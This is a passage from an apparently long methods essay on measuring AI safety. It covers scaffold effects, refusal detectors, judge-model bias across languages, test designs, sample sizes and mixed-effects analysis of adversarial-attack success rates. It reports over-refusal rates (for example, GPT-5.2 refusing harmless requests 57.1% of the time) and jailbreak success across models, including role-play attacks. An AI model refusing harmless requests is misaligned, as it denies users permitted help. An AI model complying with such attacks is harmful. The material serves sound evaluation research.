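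Gringras then added the options to every worker's prompt and reran 200 items from BBQ and TruthfulQA on five models. Opus gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 with ordinary map-reduce and 186 with the options restored. DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 2 and GPT-5.2 recovered between 40% and 66% of their losses. Llama 4 recovered none; it gave 158 safe answers when asked directly and 143 with either version of map-reduce. The missing options explain much of the drop for some models, but not all of it. The new prompts also told the workers to consider the options, which may have contributed to the recovery.

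On XSTest and OR-Bench, which have no answer options for map-reduce to drop, map-reduce raised the score by 8.4 points. Three quarters of the requests in the combined set are harmless, so the score mostly reflects over-refusal. GPT-5.2's over-refusal rate fell from 57.1% to 37.1%. But Llama 4's refusal rate on unsafe requests also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%, so the share it did not refuse tripled.

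The pooled result for sycophancy is just as uninformative. Map-reduce changed the rate of non-sycophantic answers by 0.4 points on average, but Opus's rate fell by 16.8 points, from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's rose by 18.8, from 11.0% to 29.8%. In an exploratory analysis, Gringras found more sycophancy when the sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions (74.6%, against 60.3% otherwise). Opus included such details in half the items and Llama 4 in a quarter. This may explain some of the divergence, but what to include was left to the models, so the comparison does not establish a cause.

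### Half a percent of the variance

Gringras also divided the variation in the outcomes among its sources. The benchmark accounted for 15.1% and the scaffold for 0.5%. A scaffold can matter and still have a small share, because the outcomes are zeros and ones, and 77.6% of their variation lies among responses with the same model, scaffold and benchmark. The four pooled rates above have a variance of about 0.0009, compared with about 0.19 for all the outcomes, so a 7-point drop in one of the four configurations accounts for roughly half a percent of the variation. The scaffold's share also averages over effects in opposite directions. For DeepSeek on TruthfulQA alone, the best and worst configurations differed by 47.5 points. The benchmark's share is large mostly because models pass about 91% of the BBQ items and 34% of the sycophancy items when asked directly.

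A second statistic, the generalizability coefficient, measures how well differences between the models' average scores would persist with other scaffolds and benchmarks. It runs from 0, if the differences come entirely from the choice of tests, to 1, if they would persist under any choice. Gringras estimated it at 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The interval covers most of the scale, which is unsurprising with only five models. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raises the estimate to 0.58. This composite safety score therefore cannot justify a deployment decision, though the result does not show that composite safety scores are unreliable in general.

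These findings are limited evidence about harmful compliance, because only 125 of the 2,617 items are requests that a model should refuse. The rest concern bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and over-refusal, which Gringras calls proxy properties. The format experiment included no harmful requests. A 20-point format effect on sycophancy is a good reason to test for a format effect on harmful compliance, but it is not an estimate of that effect's size.

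Opus 4.6 was both a subject of the study and the main tool for building its test software. When Opus's results are excluded, the map-reduce effect shrinks from 7.3 to 5.6 points but remains clear, while the small effects of ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold are no longer statistically significant. Excluding those results cannot remove any influence Opus had on the prompts and scoring code used for the other models. Gringras tested all the models with the same code and has published it, but determining whether Opus's role in building it affected the results will take a replication with independently built software.

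Gringras changed parts of the preregistered plan. The analysis used a simpler logistic regression, with standard errors that allow for repeated items, instead of the planned mixed-effects model. The original sycophancy items turned out to test facts about AI, so Gringras kept them as a control and used a new set to measure sycophancy.

### Finding the answer in the reply

Even a multiple-choice test needs a rule for extracting the answer from each reply. Llama 4 tends to reason at length and may mention several options before it answers. When Gringras's program took the last valid answer in each reply instead of the first, Llama 4's accuracy on BBQ rose from 76.7% to 93.0%. In a side experiment with commercial agent software, another program searched for any single capital letter and counted the pronoun "I" as an answer. Because one product tended to produce long replies and another single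 letters, this error created most of an apparent 48-point gap between them, which shrank to 15 points after correction. Gringras found the mistake by reading the replies, after a systematic check of alternative analyses had failed to reveal it.

Detecting refusals is harder. A simple detector searches for phrases such as "I can't help with that". An earlier version of the study used one for XSTest and OR-Bench, and its agreement with the later judge model was only 0.35 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The detector was especially unreliable on long replies from scaffolds, because it tended to classify discussion of a request as partial compliance.

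The choice of detector changed four of the study's five exploratory findings. A 28.6-point drop in one measure of agreement disappeared with the judge as the detector. DeepSeek's apparent 14.2-point weakening on borderline requests became a 3.6-point change in the opposite direction. The share of sub-calls that seemed to leak harmful information fell from 39.3% to 4.4%. A distinction among three types of safety behavior held only for clear-cut requests. Only the reduction in over-refusal under map-reduce stayed nearly the same, at 13.7 points instead of 15.3.

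A list of refusal phrases will also miss more refusals in some languages than in others. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report on a joint test in which government AI safety institutes ran two models in ten languages. Replies in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid direct refusals, which would seem impolite. A translated list of blunt English refusals would miss many of the indirect ones and make the models look more compliant than they were.

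### Replies that neither refuse nor help

A model that knows a language poorly may answer a harmful request with gibberish. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), two judges labeled Llama 3 8B's replies to 315 requests in each of ten languages as safe, unsafe or invalid. For English, GPT-4o labeled 9 replies unsafe and none invalid. For Swahili, it labeled 129 unsafe and 94 invalid, out of 311 with a usable label. The unsafe rate in Swahili is 41% if the invalid replies are counted in the total and 59% if they are dropped. The second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, labeled 71 Swahili replies invalid, which gives rates of 42% and 55%.

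The harmful compliance rate is a share of all harmful requests, so invalid replies stay in the denominator. But invalid replies are poor evidence of safety, because a later version of the model that writes better Swahili will refuse some of the same requests and comply with others. Testers should therefore also report the rate of invalid replies for each condition.

Some judges' instructions make it impossible to tell refusals from incoherent replies. Under the prompt in *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), for example, the judge counts both as safe. *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, has separate labels for safe, unsafe, refused and ambiguous replies. The institutes in the joint test added a "not applicable" label for edge cases during annotation. They also found replies, in languages including Cantonese, Malay and Telugu, that opened with a warning and then gave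 partial harmful instructions. A refusal detector that checks only the opening would record these as refusals.

Unreadable answers cause the same difficulty in scaffolds. In Gringras's multiple-choice data, the program found no valid answer in 0.3% of Opus's direct replies but in 5.7% of its map-reduce replies. The drop from direct to map-reduce is 14.7 points if those replies are counted as unsafe and 10.7 points if they are excluded.

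### A judge that misses more in one language

Judge models have largely replaced phrase lists, but they have blind spots of their own. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found that judges were more reliable on overt harm, such as violence, than on unsafe financial advice, and that the language and style of a reply could affect their consistency. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) includes a direct check. GPT-4o graded the same replies twice, once in the original language and once in English translation. In one language, the share it labeled harmful rose from 49.3% to 58.7%, and in another from 48.7% to 51.3%. The model under test had done nothing different. (The check does not reveal which rate is closer to the truth, since translation can add or remove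 harmful detail.)

Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for what such errors do to a result. Let p be the true harmful compliance rate, s the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and f the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly flags. The expected reported rate is

s × p + f × (1 − p).

Suppose a model complies with 20% of harmful requests in English and in a second language. The judge wrongly flags 2% of acceptable replies in both, but misses 5% of the harmful ones in English and 25% in the second language. The reported rates are then

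English: 0.95 × 20% + 0.02 × 80% = 20.6%

Second language: 0.75 × 20% + 0.02 × 80% = 16.6%.

The second language looks 4 points safer only because the judge is worse at that language. With 10,000 replies in each language, the difference is about seven standard errors, so it would pass any significance test.

A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still report different rates of harmful replies when the true rates are the same. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, both systems have a true rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly. The expected reported rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more harmful replies from the first system and raises more false alarms about the second. A single agreement figure averaged over languages, such as the 94% in *When Safety Speaks a Language* or the kappa of 0.63 in *IndicSafe*, therefore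 cannot show that comparisons between languages are fair. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a study with even less evidence, an evaluation of Arabic replies whose only quantitative support for the judge came from English.

### Correcting the rate with human labels

If s and f are known, the formula can be solved for the true rate:

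p = (reported rate − f) / (s − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for imperfect tests, such as tests for a disease. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to judge models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and add a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in s and f as well as in the reported rate.

To apply the correction in the example, people label replies in the second language until they have 200 harmful and 200 acceptable ones. The judge flags 150 of the harmful replies and 4 of the acceptable ones, so s is 75% and f is 2%. The corrected rate is (16.6 − 2) / (75 − 2), or 20%. If the reported rate came from 2,000 replies, the 95% interval is about 16% to 23%. The interval without the correction, 15% to 18%, is narrower but excludes the true rate. People must also look for harmful replies among those the judge hasn't flagged, because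 otherwise the judge will appear to miss none.

The method assumes that s and f are the same in the labeled sample as in the test. The share of harmful replies can differ between the two, so testers can add extra harmful examples to the labeled sample. Lee and colleagues show that several other corrections become biased when that share differs. But labels from English replies are little help in estimating s for Hindi replies, and labels from short chats may be little help for long agent transcripts. Testers need a separate labeled sample for each condition in which the judge might behave differently, which soon becomes expensive.

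At the low rates a safety claim requires, false alarms matter more than misses. With this judge, even a model that never complied would have a reported rate of 2%, which would use up a 2% tolerance. Suppose the judge flags 50 of 2,000 replies, or 2.5%. The corrected estimate is 0.7%, but its upper bound is about 3%, because 200 acceptable replies are too few to estimate f precisely. A better method is for people to read all 50 flagged replies, which eliminates the false alarms, and then estimate how many harmful replies the judge missed.

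Sometimes correcting the judge isn't worthwhile. Lee and colleagues examined seven judges on a benchmark of human preferences between chatbots and found that none would, even after correction, give a more precise estimate than using the same number of human labels directly on the test.

The correction also assumes the human labels are correct. In the joint test, annotators occasionally changed their minds when they reread a prompt, and most languages had few reviewers. If the Hindi annotator is more lenient than the English one, the corrected results will include that difference. *IndicSafe* used 18 annotators who each knew English and at least one Indic language. Annotators like these could label replies in both languages, which would at least show whether they apply the same standard to both.

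### Comparing models without labels

For many languages and subjects, no labeled set exists. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) proposes three checks on a scoring procedure for such cases. The procedure should separate a normal model from a copy whose refusal behavior has been removed. The model under test should explain more of the variation in scores than the other models in the procedure do. Repeating the test should give similar scores.

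Gautam and colleagues tried this on Norwegian scenarios. An auditor model held a conversation with the model under test, and a judge model graded the severity of any failure. The scores separated normal models from altered ones well. With the stronger auditors and judges, a randomly chosen run of a normal model outscored one of an altered model at least 89% of the time. The model under test explained the largest share of the variance (0.52), followed by the auditor (0.28) and the judge (0.25). These are partial shares, which need not add up to 1. A single run of a normal model typically differed from that model's ten-run average by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, so the researchers recommend ten runs.

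A judge could pass these checks and still be unusable. The smallest judge gave a minor or passing grade to 44% of the failures that a much stronger model had graded as severe, while two larger judges did so for about 10%. Gautam and colleagues also found that a very strong auditor could push even the normal models toward the bottom of the scale, leaving little difference to measure.

They therefore limit their claims to differences between models under one fixed set of scenarios, auditor, judge and settings. If the judge is too harsh on every model, much of that harshness cancels when one model's score is subtracted from another's. The difference is useful to an agency choosing between two models for a Norwegian service, but much less useful for finding an operating envelope, which requires actual failure rates. The cancellation also doesn't extend to comparing one model in two languages,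 because the judge may be harsh in Norwegian and lenient in English.

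## Choosing which combinations of conditions to test

Suppose a developer wants to test an assistant in 6 languages, at 4 context lengths, with 3 levels of tool access, under 4 personas (roles that the operator tells the model to play) and in 5 subject areas. That makes 6 × 4 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 1,440 conditions, or 144,000 trials with 100 prompts per condition. Adding one more covariate with two values, such as whether the user attaches an image, would double both numbers.

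Even so, 100 prompts are too few to show from a condition's own results that it meets a 2% tolerance, since that takes about 150 prompts without a failure. The developer has to pool results across conditions in a regression, and the choice of conditions determines which effects the regression can estimate.

### The full grid

A full factorial design tests every combination of values. *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026) used a small one, with 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conditions. The conversation had one turn or several, the treatment was evidence-based or alternative, and the question's framing was positive or negative. The risky questions were those that promoted an alternative treatment or cast doubt on an evidence-based one. Someone who started with a positive question about an evidence-based treatment and changed only one factor at a time from that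 baseline would test both kinds of risky question. They would miss negative questions about alternative treatments, which agree with the evidence, as the baseline question does.

In a full grid, each trial also counts toward the results for every factor. In the larger example, the 144,000 trials include 24,000 for each language and 48,000 for each level of tool access.

Testers should run the same prompts in every condition. If the Hindi prompts differ from the English ones, a higher rate in Hindi may only mean that its prompts were harder to refuse. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the gain in precision for two models that answer the same n questions, and the formula works equally well for one model in two conditions, A and B:

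variance of the difference = [Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)] / n.

The covariance is positive when the same prompts tend to produce failures in both conditions, and it reduces the variance of the difference. Suppose 1,000 harmful prompts produce 20 failures in English and 40 in Hindi, a difference of 2 percentage points, and 15 of the prompts produce failures in both. With pairing, only the 5 prompts that fail in English alone and the 25 that fail in Hindi alone affect the difference, and its 95% interval is 0.9 to 3.1 points. If the two sets of prompts were unrelated, the interval would be 0.5 to 3.5 points.

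The grid's 144,000 trials consist of 500 prompts, 100 per subject area, each run in 288 conditions. Comparisons between languages pair the results for the same prompt, using all 500 prompts. Each prompt covers only one subject area, such as weapons or fraud, so comparisons between subject areas set one group of 100 prompts against another.

### Leaving out part of the grid

A fractional factorial design keeps a balanced part of the grid. A page of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, explains the smallest case, in which testers run four of the eight combinations of three yes/no covariates. They code each value as −1 or +1 and set the third covariate to the product of the other two. Take the invented model whose harmful compliance jumps only when Hindi and tools combine, and assume that context length makes no difference to it. The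 four conditions are then:

| Language | Tools | Context | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | No | Long | 1% |
| English | Yes | Short | 2% |
| Hindi | No | Short | 2% |
| Hindi | Yes | Long | 21% |

The long contexts average 11% and the short ones 2%. A tester would conclude that long contexts are dangerous, when the problem is Hindi combined with tools. Statisticians call this confounding. The design gives one number for the effect of context plus the interaction of language and tools, and testing more prompts would make that number more precise without separating the two effects. NIST points out that the estimate is fine if the interaction is small, an assumption known as sparsity of effects. That is a bad starting assumption for a safety test, since finding interactions is one of its main purposes.

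Testing a larger fraction of the combinations mixes fewer effects together. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested five changes to the design of a small language model using 16 of the 32 combinations, and measured the model's error in predicting text, not its safety. This design separates the effects of single changes from the interactions between pairs, but it mixes each pair's interaction with that of the other three changes. Sengupta trained every configuration twice, and notes that repetition measures the noise without separating the mixed effects. A small estimate could still be the sum of two large effects of opposite sign. Testing changes one at a time can also mislead. One change reduced the error by 0.019 when Sengupta added it alone to the basic model, but made almost no difference on average across the 16 combinations.

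When covariates have more than two values, an algorithm can choose which combinations to test. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) plans to test 242 of the 30,720 possible combinations of eight covariates. The algorithm starts with 242 random combinations and repeatedly swaps one for whichever unused combination most improves the overall precision of the estimates. The 242 combinations are ten more than the regression's 232 coefficients, which allows a rough estimate of the noise.

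The same count for the 1,440 conditions gives 1 coefficient for the general level, 17 for the separate covariates and 113 for their pairwise interactions. The developer would need to test at least 131 conditions, about 9% of the grid, and would have to assume that interactions among three or more covariates are negligible.

### Every pair at least once

Any two values of different covariates, such as Hindi and a short context, also appear together in one of the table's four rows. A list of conditions with this property is a pairwise covering array. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) use the same four-row pattern to test software on two operating systems, two processors and two network protocols.

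For the 1,440 conditions, a pairwise array needs at least 30 rows, because 6 languages and 5 subject areas form 30 pairs and each row can contain only one of them. One way to build an array with exactly 30 rows is to number five of the languages and the five subject areas from 0 to 4, then make a row for each combination of language l and subject area s. The remainder when l + s is divided by 5 determines the context length, the remainder for l + 2s determines the persona, and the remainder for l + 3s determines the tool access. Where a remainder has no matching value, any value can be used. These 25 rows contain every pair except those with the sixth language, and five more rows can supply the rest. At 100 prompts per row, the test takes 3,000 trials.

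Software engineers rely on such arrays because most bugs need only a few conditions to appear. Kuhn and colleagues report that in a web server, a single value caused roughly 40% of failures, two values together caused another 30%, and three or fewer accounted for almost 90%. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore recommends covering all combinations of four to six values rather than only pairs. In the example, covering every set of three values takes at least 120 rows, and covering every set of four takes at least 480, which is a third of the grid.

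A covering array can reveal a failure, but it does not estimate a rate for each condition. Thirty rows leave 1,410 conditions untested and are too few to determine 131 coefficients. Hindi and fraud appear together in only one row, with one context length, one persona and one level of tool access, so a high rate there could come from any of the five values or from a combination of them. *TestifAI* (2026) makes the same criticism of covering arrays in neural network testing, that they are designed for coverage rather than for predicting how interactions affect behavior.

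The arrays may also find fewer failures in AI models than in ordinary software. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) gave four models 1,500 questions about images, and combined five kinds of image damage with five kinds of text error, each at four strengths, for 400 combinations. Of the questions that two Qwen models answered correctly under each change alone, 26% and 29% failed under at least one combination, although fewer than 0.6% of the combined trials failed. With 25 further trials per question, a pairwise array found 53–57% of these vulnerable questions, random choice found 43–44%, and starting with the strongest changes found 65–68%.

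An order learned from the failures of other models did best, at about 80%. The study used small models and measured wrong answers rather than harmful compliance. Still, a safety tester with records from earlier models would do well to start with the conditions where those models failed, and to reserve some trials for conditions whose rates turn out to be close to the tolerance.

### How many prompts

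The power of a test is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size if that difference exists. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, recommends that evaluators weigh power against budget when they choose the number of items and trials. The guidance does not cover refusal testing.

Miller's sample-size formula can fill the gap. Suppose testers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% in English to 4% in Hindi, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. For a paired test with one reply per prompt in each condition, the number of prompts is

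n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / δ²,

where δ is the difference, here 0.02, and v is the variance of the difference for a single prompt. If 3% of prompts have different outcomes in the two languages, as in the earlier example, v is 0.03 − 0.02² = 0.0296, and n is about 580. With different prompts in each language, v would be 0.058 and the test would need about 1,140 prompts per language. (These are rough figures, since only about 17 of the 580 prompts would have different outcomes.) Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number if v stays the same.

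Running 58 prompts ten times each doesn't give testers the 580 independent results they need. Suppose a model always gives harmful help on 5 of 100 prompts and never does on the other 95. One reply to each prompt gives a rate of 5% with a standard error of 2.2 points. Ten replies to each give the same 5%, but a formula that treats them as 1,000 independent results gives a standard error of 0.7 points, even though the extra replies add no information about prompts outside the 100.

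In Miller's notation, the variance of the estimated rate is

[Var(x) + σ²/K] / n,

where x is a prompt's own failure probability, σ² is the average variance among replies to the same prompt, and K is the number of replies to each. More replies shrink only the second term. In Miller's example, with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, two replies per question reduce the variance by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number reduces it by more than two thirds. For a fixed total of n × K replies, the variance is smallest when K is 1.

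Translations cause the same problem. One mathematics benchmark has 250 questions, each in ten languages, for a total of 2,500. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error of the average score rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

How much this matters depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on all similar items. Repeats can settle the first, but a safety claim about future requests concerns the second. Repeats also help diagnose failures. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends several runs per task because an agent that always fails the same tasks needs a different fix from one that fails unpredictably.

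Some testers set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its replies, to zero to avoid running each prompt more than once. Miller advises against this unless zero is the setting under study. If the reply is a single yes or no, a prompt that gets a yes 30% of the time at the normal temperature would never get one at zero.

### Showing that two conditions are close enough

A test that finds no significant difference between English and Hindi has not shown that they are equal. It may have used too few prompts. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof, and the usual version, called TOST for "two one-sided tests", works as follows:

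1. Before testing, choose a margin m, the largest difference that would not matter in practice.
2. Run the same prompts in both conditions, and compute the difference d and its standard error.
3. Test whether the data rule out a true difference of −m or lower, at the 5% level.
4. Test whether they rule out a true difference of +m or higher, also at the 5% level.
5. Declare the conditions equivalent only if both tests succeed. This happens when the whole 90% interval, d ± 1.645 standard errors, lies between −m and +m.

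These examples use an equivalence margin of 1 percentage point. In a test with 200 prompts, 3 fail in English and 4 in Hindi, with 2 failing in both. The difference is 0.5 points and the 90% interval runs from −0.9 to 1.9, so the test shows neither a difference nor equivalence. In a test with 2,000 prompts, 30 fail in English and 36 in Hindi, with 18 failing in both. The difference is 0.3 points and the 90% interval runs from −0.2 to 0.8, so the two rates are equivalent within the margin.

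Whether two conditions count as equivalent depends largely on the margin chosen. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, found significant differences between the languages for four models, the largest of 4.8 points, but still declared the languages equivalent for all four because its margin was 10 points. That may be reasonable for puzzles. For harmful compliance, even under the 2-point margin that Gringras used for scaffolds, a rate could double from 2% to 4% and still count as equivalent.

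*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model, stored in less memory, performs as well as the original, and found that none had a margin for acceptable differences set in advance. In Singh's own experiment, two compressed versions of one model scored within 0.58 points of each other on 1,000 mathematics problems, but 9.1% of the answers changed from right to wrong between the versions and 8.5% from wrong to right. Two conditions can likewise have equal harmful compliance rates but fail on different requests, so testers should report the number of changed outcomes alongside the difference in rates.

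Showing equivalence within 2 points with 80% power would take about 3,780 problems when the true difference is zero, not the 2,730 that Singh calculates. Singh's formula allows a 20% chance of failing each of the two required tests, which leaves a 60% chance of passing both.

### Scales for length, tools and language

The regression also needs a number or a category for each covariate value. For example, the context lengths might be 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens. If testers enter the raw counts, the last step, of 48,000 tokens, must change the log-odds 16 times as much as the first, of 3,000. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, all three steps are equal, and the coefficient is the change in log-odds per doubling. With a coefficient of 0.2, the six doublings from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens add 1.2 to the log-odds and raise a rate of 1% to about 3.2%. The logarithmic scale is also an assumption,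 which testers can check by giving each length its own coefficient and seeing whether the four lie near a line. This check would reveal a model that behaves well up to 16,000 tokens and then deteriorates abruptly.

Tool access has an order but no natural unit. The three levels might be no tools, tools that only read, and tools that also act, for example by sending email. Coding them 0, 1 and 2 would force both steps to have the same effect. Two yes/no covariates, one for having any tools and one for having tools that act, are better because they give each step its own coefficient. The second coefficient measures the effect of moving from read-only tools to tools that can also act.

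Languages have no order, but testers can group them by how much training text exists in each, for example as high-, medium- and low-resource. The group may help predict the rate in a language outside the test. However, few developers publish how much of each language they trained on, so testers usually have to use a proxy such as the amount of public web text, with all the risks that edge density had in face recognition. Six languages in three groups also leave only two per group, so testers can hardly tell an effect of scarce training text from a peculiarity of those two languages, however many prompts they run. They should give each language its own term within its group, and assign the groups before they see any results.

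### Fixing the plan and holding conditions back

With 113 pairwise interaction coefficients, about 6 would pass a 5% significance test by chance even if none were real. A researcher who reports only the striking ones is therefore likely to report some that are due to chance. The software library described in *evalci* (2026) corrects for this by adjusting the results of every comparison, but no software can correct for comparisons that the researcher tried and left out.

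Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before collecting data. Gringras calls it "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks whether such a plan states the scope, the intended claims, the methods and the rules for selecting tasks. For an operating envelope, the plan should also list the conditions, the tolerance, the equivalence margins, how invalid replies will be treated and the interactions the regression will include.

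A plan is more convincing if its writers could not have seen the data. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tried its protocol on 14 existing models, registered it on March 25, 2026, and then applied it to six models that did not exist on that date.

A good fit to the data that produced the regression is weak evidence about other conditions. To test the regression, testers should hold out whole conditions, such as every trial that combines Hindi, tools that act and 64,000 tokens, fit the regression to the remaining data, and compare its predictions with the held-out results. Holding out random trials makes the test too easy, because other trials from the same condition, often with the same prompts, remain in the fit. Suppose the regression predicts a 4% failure rate for 500 held-out trials with different prompts. About 12 to 29 failures would be consistent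 with that prediction, and the range would be somewhat wider if the prediction itself is uncertain. If the testers count 45 failures, the regression probably lacks an interaction.

Holding out an entire language is a harder test, because the regression then has no coefficient for that language and its prediction has to come from the language's group. Wan and Wang did something similar when they learned orders of testing from two sources of questions and tried them on a third. At 25 trials per question, an order learned from the same model's earlier failures beat starting with the strongest changes in 11 of 12 comparisons and tied in the other. They also kept all questions about the same image in one part of the data, so that no image was used for both learning and evaluation. Safety testers need to keep each prompt and its translations together in the same way.

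## Fitting a mixed-effects model to safety outcomes

The regression for a safety test has the same form as the one for face recognition, with prompts in the place of people and a second random effect for judges. Suppose testers send harmful prompts in English and Hindi, with and without tools, and several judges label each reply. The probability p that judge j labels a reply to prompt i as harmful compliance follows

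log( p / (1 − p) ) = β₀ + β₁ × Hindi + β₂ × tools + β₃ × Hindi × tools + u_i + v_j,

where "Hindi" and "tools" are 1 if present and 0 if not. The interaction β₃ counts only when both are 1. The random effect u_i is how much more easily prompt i gets through than a typical prompt, and v_j is how much more readily judge j applies the label. As with faces, the fit assumes a normal distribution for each and estimates its standard deviation.

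The random effects for judge and prompt are crossed, meaning that several judges label replies to the same prompts and every judge sees many prompts. If each judge had a separate batch of prompts, a high rate of unsafe labels in one batch could come from a strict judge or from prompts that easily elicit unsafe replies, and no analysis could separate the two.

A test of several models can add a third random effect, w_m, but only if the testers regard those models as a sample from a larger group. A safety claim about one named product needs that product's own rate, so the product gets a fixed effect or a separate regression.

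In an invented example, the log-odds coefficients are −4 for the baseline, +1.0 for Hindi and +1.5 for tools, with no interaction. English without tools then has a rate of 1.8%. Hindi alone raises it to 4.7%, tools alone raise it to 7.6%, and the two together give log-odds of −1.5, or 18.2%. Adding the two separate increases to the baseline rate would give only 10.5%. The combination can therefore add extra risk even when a tester finds no interaction on the log-odds scale. With an interaction of +0.8, the rate for Hindi with tools becomes 33.2%.

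### The typical prompt and the average over prompts

All these rates are for a typical prompt, whose u_i is zero, but a safety claim requires the average rate over the pool. You can compute this average by drawing many values of u_i from the fitted distribution, adding each to the log-odds, converting each result to a probability and taking the mean.

The table does this with a standard deviation of 1.74, which *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) estimated for a set of adversarial prompts.

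| Condition | Log-odds | Typical prompt | Average over prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, no tools | −4.0 | 1.8% | 5.5% |
| Hindi, no tools | −3.0 | 4.7% | 11.2% |
| English, tools | −2.5 | 7.6% | 15.4% |
| Hindi, tools, no interaction | −1.5 | 18.2% | 27.0% |
| Hindi, tools, interaction of +0.8 | −0.7 | 33.2% | 38.7% |

At a tolerance of 2%, English without tools would be inside the envelope if judged by the typical-prompt column, but its average rate is nearly three times the tolerance. With this spread, the typical prompt's rate would have to be about 0.5% for the average to be 2%. Regression software often reports the typical rate by default because it sets the random effects to zero in predictions.

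The gap exists because a few prompts cause most of the failures. In the first row, a prompt two standard deviations above the middle gets through 37% of the time, and the most permissive sixth of prompts accounts for about two thirds of all failures. (The judge's term stays at zero in these averages. A judge's strictness is measurement error, so testers should correct for it instead of averaging over it.)

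In the first row, the average hides a mean failure rate of about 40% on the worst 5% of prompts. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, recommend reporting the mean over the worst 5% of prompts for this reason. They scored 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts, and ranking the models by this measure instead of the average swapped only one neighboring pair. The tail measure therefore helped little in choosing among those models, but it would still matter to an operator whose users might concentrate on the worst prompts.

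### Four models in English and Mexican Spanish

Ford and colleagues used crossed random effects to analyze 363 adversarial scenarios, which 26 experienced testers had written in English for an earlier study. The scenarios covered illegal activities, disinformation and unethical behavior. Each had a text-only version and one with an image. Two native speakers translated them into Mexican Spanish, and a third checked the translations. The researchers sent every version to four models and kept one reply each, for 2,904 replies per language. Nine native speakers of each language then rated every reply in that language from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), which gave 52,272 ratings. Ford and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the rating was above 1.

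| Model | English, image | English, text | Spanish, image | Spanish, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.9% | 11.6% | 10.5% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 18.6% | 17.7% | 12.0% | 10.5% |
| Pixtral Large | 45.5% | 55.4% | 30.7% | 33.3% |
| Qwen Omni | 31.9% | 30.5% | 34.8% | 36.4% |

Overall, attacks succeeded less often in Spanish (22.6%) than in English (27.8%), but the average describes none of the models well. Claude's rate hardly changed, GPT-5's and Pixtral's fell, and Qwen's rose. As a result, Pixtral was the most vulnerable model in English (50.5%, against 31.2% for Qwen), but Qwen was the most vulnerable in Spanish (35.6%, against 32.0% for Pixtral). Applying the same correction for Spanish to every model could not produce this change in ranking, so the regression needs a term for each combination of model and language.

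The standard deviation among prompts, 1.74, is also larger than the standard deviation among models, about 1.2. The models' estimated log-odds, relative to Claude's, are 0, 0.36, 1.92 and 2.45. A different selection of scenarios could therefore change the published rates a great deal.

Ford and colleagues go further and argue that attacks through wording and attacks through images succeed by different mechanisms. Changing from English to Spanish multiplied the odds of success by 0.45 for role-play and by 1.58 for harmful images. They reason that a more lenient Spanish panel, or less forceful translations, would have shifted every kind of attack the same way. But either could have affected the attacks differently. Translation should weaken an attack that depends on clever wording more than one that depends on a picture, and the Spanish panel may have been stricter about pictures. Every English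 rating came from one panel and every Spanish rating from the other, so the language effect includes any difference between the panels. Having bilingual raters score both sets would have helped separate the two.

The comparison of Pixtral with Qwen is more reliable because the same people rated both models within each language. A panel's general strictness therefore cancels out, and rater bias could produce a reversal only if a panel favored one model's replies. The reversal also appears in a second regression on the full five-point scale, so it doesn't depend on the cutoff for success.

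Because that line sits just above 1, the rates include replies that a rater found only mildly harmful. They are probably higher than they would be under a definition of harmful compliance that requires real help.

The intervals are probably too narrow as well. The nine ratings of a reply all reflect that reply's peculiarities, but the regression has random intercepts only for scenarios and raters. After adjusting for scenario and rater, it therefore treats the nine ratings as independent. If all nine raters always agreed, each model would have only 726 independent results per language. The Spanish gap of 3.6 points between Qwen and Pixtral would then have a standard error of about 2.5 points, ignoring any gain in precision from pairing the results by scenario, and could easily be chance. The English gap of 19.3 points would remain clear. Pixtral's large disadvantage in English evidently disappeared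 in Spanish, but it is less certain that Qwen is the more vulnerable model in Spanish.

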